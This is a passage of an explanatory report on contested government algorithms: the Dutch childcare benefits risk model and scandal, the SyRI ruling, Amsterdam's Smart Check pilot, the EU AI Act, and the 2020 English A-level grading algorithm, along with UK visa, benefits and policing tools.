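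In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three violations of privacy law. The benefits office had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens on file, used citizenship in the model and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The regulator found the last two discriminatory. Nationality has some bearing on the benefit, because a foreigner must be living in the country legally to receive it. But the citizenship indicator did not test for legal residence, so it rated a foreigner with a valid residence permit as a greater risk than a Dutch citizen. The office could have checked the permit instead.

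The minister accepted the findings and said this should never have happened. The regulator increased the fine partly because the head of the tax authority had wrongly told it in 2017 that the office held no data on second nationalities.

The Dutch tax office received a larger fine of €3.7 million in April 2022 for a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters (Associated Press, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). The two cases overlap, but only some of the childcare parents were on the blacklist (DutchNews.nl, 2022).

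### Did an algorithm cause the scandal?

Many families came under suspicion through their childcare agency rather than the model. In August 2013, after a case in which Bulgarians had claimed benefits they were not entitled to, the tax authority set up a team known as CAF to look for organised fraud. After a tip that, for example, a childminder had too many children or many parents had logged in from one internet address, the team and the benefits office examined the agency's clients as a group. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families.

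Officials also used nationality in these investigations. After a tip about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they retrieved data on all of the roughly 6,000 Ghanaian nationals who had claimed childcare benefit.

The tax authority now says that CAF has taken too much of the blame. In Belastingdienst's *Reactie onderzoek deel II naar de werkwijze van het voormalig Combiteam Aanpak* (2024), the state secretary told parliament that the accountancy firm KPMG had examined 591 of the team's files and found that nationality played a part in seven. The team could give advice but had no power to stop a benefit. However, KPMG could not fully check another 102 files because they were too unclear. The data protection authority also found that officials had requested nationality in all 213 database searches in fraud cases between May 2018 and February 2019. They were therefore collecting it routinely, even if they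 seldom recorded relying on it.

Nobody can divide the victims neatly between these causes, because several could affect the same family. The model selected more than 80,000 people for review, over either childcare or rent benefit, and about 5,500 of them were later officially recognised as victims of the scandal. If 35,000 parents were affected, as the University of Antwerp's summary estimates, the model had selected about 16% of them at some point. This figure is rough because it includes people reviewed only for rent benefit and misses families whose risk scores officials had added to group fraud cases.

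Parents selected by the model do not seem to have fared worse than other people under review. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* compared them with parents whom the office had checked because their benefit was large. Excluding parents whom the researchers chose because they were victims, 146 of the 500 in the model's group were recognised victims, compared with 145 of the 500 in the other group. Officials marked more of the model's cases for future manual checks (233 of 600, against 186). Because the researchers took equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased claims from each group, they could compare how officials handled the cases but not how often each group lost money.

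Records collected by the data protection authority contradict the University of Antwerp's summary, which gives algorithms a larger role and says that benefits stopped without any human review. The authority had no reason to favor the office it was investigating, which it later fined.

The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that an algorithm caused the scandal. The model selected some of the families for review, and it disproportionately selected foreigners, single parents and poor people. Officials then decided the cases, and the repayment rule turned errors of a few hundred euros into debts of tens of thousands. Without the model, the office would still have put families through the same reviews. With a proportionate rule, the mother in the example would have owed €211, regardless of how she was selected. The rule also made the model's discrimination much more harmful, because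 a review could ruin a family.

### How it came out

Childcare agencies were among the first to notice the problem. In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, according to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens. A nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents lost their benefit. Nearly all of those parents were of foreign origin. The lawyer Eva González Pérez fought the Eindhoven parents' cases. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws investigated, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers for answers.

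On 17 December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which concluded that the treatment of the parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. A second inquiry, in 2024, found that all branches of the state had been blind to people and the law.

### Amnesty's demands and the compensation

Amnesty's *Xenophobic Machines*, published in October 2021, described the model as a "small but important" part of the scandal. It argued that using citizenship as a risk factor assumes that foreigners are more likely to cheat, which makes it a form of racial profiling. Secrecy made this worse, because parents could not challenge a score that even the reviewing official could not explain. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud programme, which gave it a reason to reclaim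 benefits even from parents who had done nothing wrong.

Amnesty demanded compensation for the discrimination, a public register of government algorithms and binding human rights assessments. It also wanted bans on self-learning algorithms in decisions with serious effects and on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them to score people for fraud or crime. The ban on proxies would be the hardest to apply, because income and single parenthood can be legitimate grounds for checking a claim but may also correlate with ethnicity.

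The government told Amnesty that considering whether someone is a Dutch citizen does not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly dismissed this. The finance ministry had accepted the regulator's opposite conclusion a year earlier.

Officials conceded more on transparency. On 26 November 2021 the government published documents on the model at parliament's request (Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021)) and promised a compulsory register of algorithms. The tax authority had already decided in 2019 to stop using nationality in enforcement unless a law explicitly allows it. But the benefits office has not given up risk scoring, and by the end of 2024 it was piloting a new model for rent benefit.

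Compensation has been slow. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money. Nearly 70,000 had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. It has continued to process claims in 2026, mainly for losses above the standard payment, and aims to finish in 2027. As of December 2024, it had not decided whether to compensate people for having been selected by the model.

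### The SyRI judgment

Campaigners had already defeated another Dutch system in court. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined public bodies' records on people's work, benefits and taxes to flag individuals for fraud investigation. The authorities used it only in neighbourhoods with many low-income households. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state, and on 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private and family life.

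The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology to pursue it, but the intrusion into people's lives has to be proportionate to that aim. Because the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, the court could not check whether the intrusion was proportionate, and people could not find out how the system had assessed them. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would make biased connections, for example with poverty or an immigrant background, though it did not find that this had happened. The government did not appeal.

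*Hollow rights victories?*, an OpenGlobalRights essay from a project that had contributed to a United Nations expert's submission in the case, argues that neither this judgment nor the cabinet's resignation changed much. The same parties returned to government under the same prime minister. They were also pursuing a bill, which critics called "Super-SyRI", to let public bodies and private companies pool and analyse even more data. Parliament passed it in 2024. The essay argues that campaigns against particular algorithms will keep changing little as long as politicians treat poor people and immigrants as suspects.

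The complaint is partly justified. The judgment ended SyRI and made it harder for the state to defend a profiling system it refuses to explain. But because the court objected to secrecy and weak safeguards, the government can try again with a better-drafted law.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to meet the critics' objections by building an open and fair fraud model called Smart Check, which was meant to pick out applications for social assistance that deserved a closer look. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* published an investigation of it in 2025. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 indicators and leaving out nationality, gender and postcode. The city consulted a council that represents benefit recipients, and the council opposed the project.

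The analysts measured bias by comparing the model's false positive rates across groups. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, even though it had no data on nationality. The analysts then reweighted the cases in the training data, which greatly reduced the gap in tests. When they tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, it was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, whom it wrongly flagged more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

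The pilot was small, so chance may explain some of the reversal. The pilot still shows that a correction can work on past cases and fail on new ones. The city learned this only because it measured the bias again after the model was in use, which the benefits office had not done systematically. The benefit recipients did not want the city to treat applicants as suspects at all, a more basic objection that was close to that of the Los Angeles abolitionists.

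### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has different rules for predicting crime and for deciding on benefits. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban also does not cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's. Even Operation LASER might have fallen outside the ban, since it scored people largely on arrests and officers' reports, and simply adding up points may not count as AI.

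The Act allows public authorities to use AI to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, but classes such systems as high-risk. Developers must examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a system, and must register it. The Dutch risk classification model would probably have come under these rules, but the all-or-nothing repayment rule would not, because it was an interpretation of benefits law that officials applied themselves.

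The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for benefit systems.

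## The 2020 A-level grading protests in the UK

England's exam-grading algorithm was in use for only four days, from 13 to 17 August 2020. About 275,000 pupils received its results on the same morning, which made its effects easy to see, whereas the Dutch scandal took years to come to light. A-levels are the exams that most English university applicants take at 18. University offers usually depend on the grades, which run from A* to E, so a pupil who misses an offer by one grade can lose the place.

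### What ministers asked for

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the summer's exams because of the pandemic. On 31 March he directed Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to standardise the replacement grades across schools and keep the national distribution similar to earlier years. This left Ofqual little room to accept teachers' grades if they were higher than usual.

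For each pupil in each subject, schools sent a centre assessment grade and a rank. The grade was the one the school thought the pupil would most likely have achieved had the exams taken place. The rank placed the pupil among classmates given the same grade, with no ties. Ofqual wanted the ranks because teachers are better at ordering pupils than at predicting their grades. In the studies it reviewed, about half of teachers' estimates were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low, but the correlation between estimated and actual grades was between 0.76 and 0.85.

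A House of Commons committee asked Ofqual to publish its method immediately. Ofqual refused because schools could have used it to work out their pupils' grades before results day, so outside statisticians could not check the full model until the grades were out.

### How the model assigned grades

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a 319-page technical report that came out on results day, explains the calculation. For each subject at each school, the exam boards began with the grades of previous pupils, over three years for A-levels. They then adjusted this record for the current pupils' results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16:

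P = c + r(q − p)

For a given grade, c is the share of the school's past pupils who achieved that grade or better. The share that would have done so if they had matched the national average for pupils with their GCSE results is p, and q is the same figure for the 2020 pupils. The difference q − p measures how much stronger or weaker the 2020 pupils are than the past ones. The weight r is the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records in the past group or the 2020 group, whichever is lower. P is the share of 2020 pupils who should get that grade or better.

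The boards then went down the school's rank order, awarding A*s until they had used up the predicted share, then As, and so on. In a large class, the teacher's proposed grades affected the outcome only through the ranking. Finally, the boards put all pupils on a national mark scale and shifted the grade boundaries to fit a national prediction for each subject. This changed the grades of the pupils closest to a boundary first.

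Small classes got different treatment because a few past results are a poor guide to the next ones. The boards measured size with a harmonic mean:

N = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

Here a is the number of pupils this year and b is the number in the past data. If N was below 5, or the school had no past results in the subject, pupils got their teachers' grades. If N was above 15, the boards used only the statistical prediction. If N was between 5 and 15, they mixed the two. For example, a class of 8 with 24 past pupils has an N of 12, so the teacher's grades counted for 30% of the predicted distribution and the statistical prediction for 70%.

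Ofqual expected this exception to raise results, since teachers tend to be optimistic. It could have cancelled the rise by marking larger classes down further, but it decided this would be unfair to the pupils in those classes.

### Why a strong pupil could miss the top grade

Suppose 20 pupils take a subject at a school where 10% of past pupils earned an A*, and their GCSE results are similar to those of earlier pupils. Then q equals p, so P is 10% and the school gets two A*s. If the teacher proposes five A*s, the pupils ranked first and second keep theirs and the other three drop to an A or lower, however good their work was. If the group's GCSE results had raised the expected share by five percentage points, the third pupil would have kept the A* too.

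A school's results in a subject vary a lot from one year to the next. Cuthbert (2020), in *A-Levels 2020*, a critique published three days before results day, used Ofqual data to estimate how much the share of A and A* grades changes. Even in groups of 20 or more, the standard deviation of the change was about 12 to 14 percentage points, or two to three pupils in a class of 20. The model could allow for such a change only if it showed up in GCSE results.

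A school with no past A*s was in a worse position. In an illustrative table from Ofqual, 36.1% of pupils with GCSE results in the top tenth of A-level students get an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth tenth. If a brilliant pupil from the top tenth replaced an average one in the school's class of 20, the school's predicted share of A*s would rise by (36.1 − 0.5)/20, or about 1.8 percentage points. That is roughly a third of one A*, which rounds to none, so the pupil would miss the top grade unless the national adjustment moved the boundary far enough. Two such pupils would raise the prediction enough to round up to one A*.

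Ofqual knew about this problem. On 6 August it said that a school could appeal if the model had affected unusually able pupils because they fell outside the school's usual pattern. The school had to make the appeal, and Ofqual expected such cases to be rare. Cuthbert complained that pupils were competing with their own classmates for a fixed number of grades. He quoted the analyst Dennis Sherwood, who said it would have been simpler to send each school its allocation of grades and ask which pupils should get them.

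### The results on 13 August

The exam boards lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000. They left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. National results still rose slightly, with A and A* grades increasing from 25.2% of the total in 2019 to 27.6%.

The increase was uneven, as the percentages of A and A* grades in Ofqual's report show:

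| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| State comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

The private schools' gain became the most damaging statistic of the week. The rule that gave small classes their teachers' grades probably explains much of it, because private schools tend to teach smaller groups. The share of A and A* grades rose by 13.3 percentage points in German, where 70% of schools had few enough pupils to qualify, compared with 0.8 points in maths, where only 9% did.

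Private schools gained more than comprehensives in absolute terms, but they started from a much higher level, and the proportional gains were similar, at 11% and 10%. At grade C and above, comprehensives gained slightly more. The colleges have the clearest grievance, since their results barely changed while almost everyone else's improved.

### How accurate and how fair was it?

Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the prediction was within one grade for more than 90% of pupils, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject. Ofqual also found that the model predicted the exact grade roughly as often as an examiner's marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's.

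Both results are too favourable to the model. The test assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly, which nobody could guarantee for 2020. "Within one grade" is also a weak standard when one grade can decide a university place. In 2020, 96.4% of the model's grades were within one grade of the teachers', even though the exam boards had lowered nearly two in five of the teachers' grades. Unlike pupils whose exams are badly marked, those graded by the model also had no paper they could ask to have re-marked.

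Ofqual's equality analysis tested whether gaps between groups had grown since 2018 and 2019, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Among pupils eligible for free school meals, a common measure of poverty, the share of A and A* grades fell from 18.1% to 18.0%, while for other pupils it rose from 24.2% to 25.1%. Much of the gap reflects differences in GCSE results. After adjusting for those and other characteristics, the poorer pupils were 0.08 of a grade behind, compared with 0.04 in 2019 and 0.08 in 2018.

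The gap between boys and girls changed more. In 2019 boys did 0.11 of a grade better than girls with similar backgrounds and GCSE results, and in 2020 that lead disappeared. Ofqual treated this as the continuation of a trend, although the lead shrank by more than twice as much as it had the year before.

The analysis is reasonable evidence that the model did not make most group inequalities much worse. But it compares the gaps with those of earlier years, which a model built on past results should be expected to reproduce. It also cannot show whether an individual able pupil at a weak school was treated unfairly, which was the protesters' main complaint.

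### The case for adjusting teachers' grades

Ofqual had good reasons for not simply using the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the combined share of A* and A grades from 25.2% to 37.7%. The combined share had changed by only about one percentage point the year before. Ofqual interviewed more than 50 school staff, and nearly all had graded pupils on how they would perform on a good day, although every year some pupils have a bad day.

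The stronger argument for adjusting grades is fairness between schools. Some schools had used their past results as a guide or cut their teachers' grades to match them, while others had not. Without adjustment, a pupil at a cautious school would lose out to an equally good pupil at a generous one. There was no time to train teachers across the country to a common standard.

The model gave individual pupils grades based partly on other pupils' results. Guy Nason, a statistician at Imperial College London, wrote that Scotland's similar model could protect the integrity of the exam system and still be unfair to individuals. Cuthbert proposed accepting slightly higher national results and letting pupils appeal using their own work as evidence. This would probably have been better than either the model or the unadjusted grades, though schools would have had to gather the evidence in the few weeks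 before university terms began.

### From Glasgow to Westminster

Scotland published its results first, on 4 August. Its exam board had lowered about 125,000 grades, roughly a quarter of the total, and critics objected to the effect on pupils from poor areas. First Minister Nicola Sturgeon said that appeals would correct individual injustices and that accepting teachers' grades would inflate results unacceptably. Pupils demonstrated in Glasgow, and on 11 August her government restored the teachers' grades.

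That night Williamson promised pupils in England that they could appeal on the basis of their mock exam results. After England's results came out on 13 August, pupils protested in Westminster over several days, some chanting "Fuck the algorithm". On 15 August Ofqual published its rules for these appeals, then withdrew them within hours.

Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old at a comprehensive in west London, began campaigning before results day. He was pleased with his own grades, but he objected to a system that treated pupils as statistics. Foxglove, a group that brings legal challenges over technology, worked with him under the slogan "grade the student, not the school". More than 250,000 people signed his petition, according to Foxglove's *We put a stop to the A Level grading algorithm!*. He and Foxglove wanted Ofqual to give more weight to teachers' grades and allow free appeals on academic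 merit.

On 14 August his solicitors wrote to Ofqual, threatening judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Leigh Day's *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020) and Foxglove's account describe the main arguments:

- Ofqual had exceeded its statutory powers.
- For many pupils it had ignored something relevant, the teacher's grade, and relied on something irrelevant, the school's past results.
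- It may have breached data protection law, including the rules on profiling.
- The results gave private school pupils an unfair advantage over equally able state school pupils in university admissions.

The second argument was probably the strongest, because it accurately described how the model treated large classes. Ofqual could have replied that it did use teachers' judgements, through their rankings, and that the minister had directed it to keep results in line with earlier years. The rankings would also have helped it deny that the decisions were fully automated, which matters in data protection law. A court might have ruled for either side.

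On 17 August Williamson and Ofqual stopped using the model's grades as the basis for results. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils received the higher of their centre assessment grade and the model's grade. As a result, at least 37.7% of grades were A or A*, one and a half times the share in 2019. The differences between cautious and generous schools, which Ofqual had tried to remove, largely returned. Some pupils had lost university places or sponsorship during the four days before the change, and Leigh Day considered a group claim on their behalf.

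### Why the government gave way

Foxglove says that it and Parfitt-Ford forced the reversal, though it also credits mass petitions and "national disgust". The legal threat is unlikely to have been the main cause, given the timing. The letter went out on a Friday and the government gave way the following Monday, before any court had considered the case. Scotland had already reversed its policy after public protest. Wales and Northern Ireland also went back to teachers' grades on 17 August, although the letter was addressed to England's regulator.

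Political pressure explains more of the government's reversal than the letter does. Once Scottish pupils had their teachers' grades back, ministers in London had to explain why English pupils applying to the same universities should not get theirs. Ministers were already retreating before the letter arrived, as their attempt to add appeals based on mock exams shows. When that plan collapsed, they had no compromise left to offer. The protests shifted attention from the statistics to particular pupils who had lost places. In September Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that it had been a mistake to believe the public would ever accept the scheme.

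The government would probably have reversed its decision without the lawsuit, but the lawsuit probably made it riskier to stand by it. A court could have ordered Ofqual to disclose more documents or to grade everyone again after term had started. The legal letter also put the protesters' complaint in precise terms.

The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the episode in March 2021. It accepted that the exam regulators had faced a very hard task and that any statistical model would have struggled to win public confidence. But it criticised their high confidence that a model could predict a single grade for each pupil while also maintaining national standards. It said they had not explained the model's limits and uncertainty well enough and should have opened it to more outside challenge. Publishing the method earlier could have exposed its unfairness to brilliant pupils at weak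 schools while there was time to design better appeals, though it would not have made the method fair to them.

### Visas, benefits and policing

Foxglove had won a clearer legal victory the week before the A-level results. With the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, it had challenged a Home Office tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green by risk. The tool used nationality as a factor, and the department kept a secret list of suspect nationalities. Officials examined red applications more sceptically and refused them more often. The campaigners argued that this was racial discrimination and that it created a feedback loop, because refusals helped to justify treating a nationality as risky. The Home Office suspended the tool on 7 August 2020, before a court could hear the case, without accepting the allegations. Litigation explains this outcome much better than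 it explains the A-level reversal, because there were no mass protests against the visa tool.

Campaigners have had less success against the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system. In 2024 Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, obtained figures on an algorithm that selects housing benefit claims for review. About two-thirds of the claims it had marked as high-risk over three years were legitimate, so some 200,000 people had faced checks because it wrongly flagged their claims. Checking claims at random might have caught even fewer errors, so the algorithm may still be useful.

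Later that year the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's fairness analysis of a model used to detect fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department withheld the details that would have shown which groups fared worse, and said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because officials make the final decision. Officials also made the decisions under the Dutch risk model, but that did not protect the parents it selected. The department is live-testing a Universal Credit model.

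British campaigns against predictive policing have concentrated on legislation. In February 2025 Amnesty International UK reported that almost three-quarters of the country's police forces had used some form of predictive policing. Most of the systems forecast where crime would happen, as PredPol did, but 11 forces had tried to predict individuals' behaviour. Amnesty argued that the data reflected racist policing and called for a ban. The ban it wants would go further than the European Union's because it would cover forecasts about places as well as people. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, joined other organisations in trying to get a ban into the Crime and Policing Bill. Liberty, a civil liberties group, has also campaigned against predictive policing. The campaigns continued in 2026.
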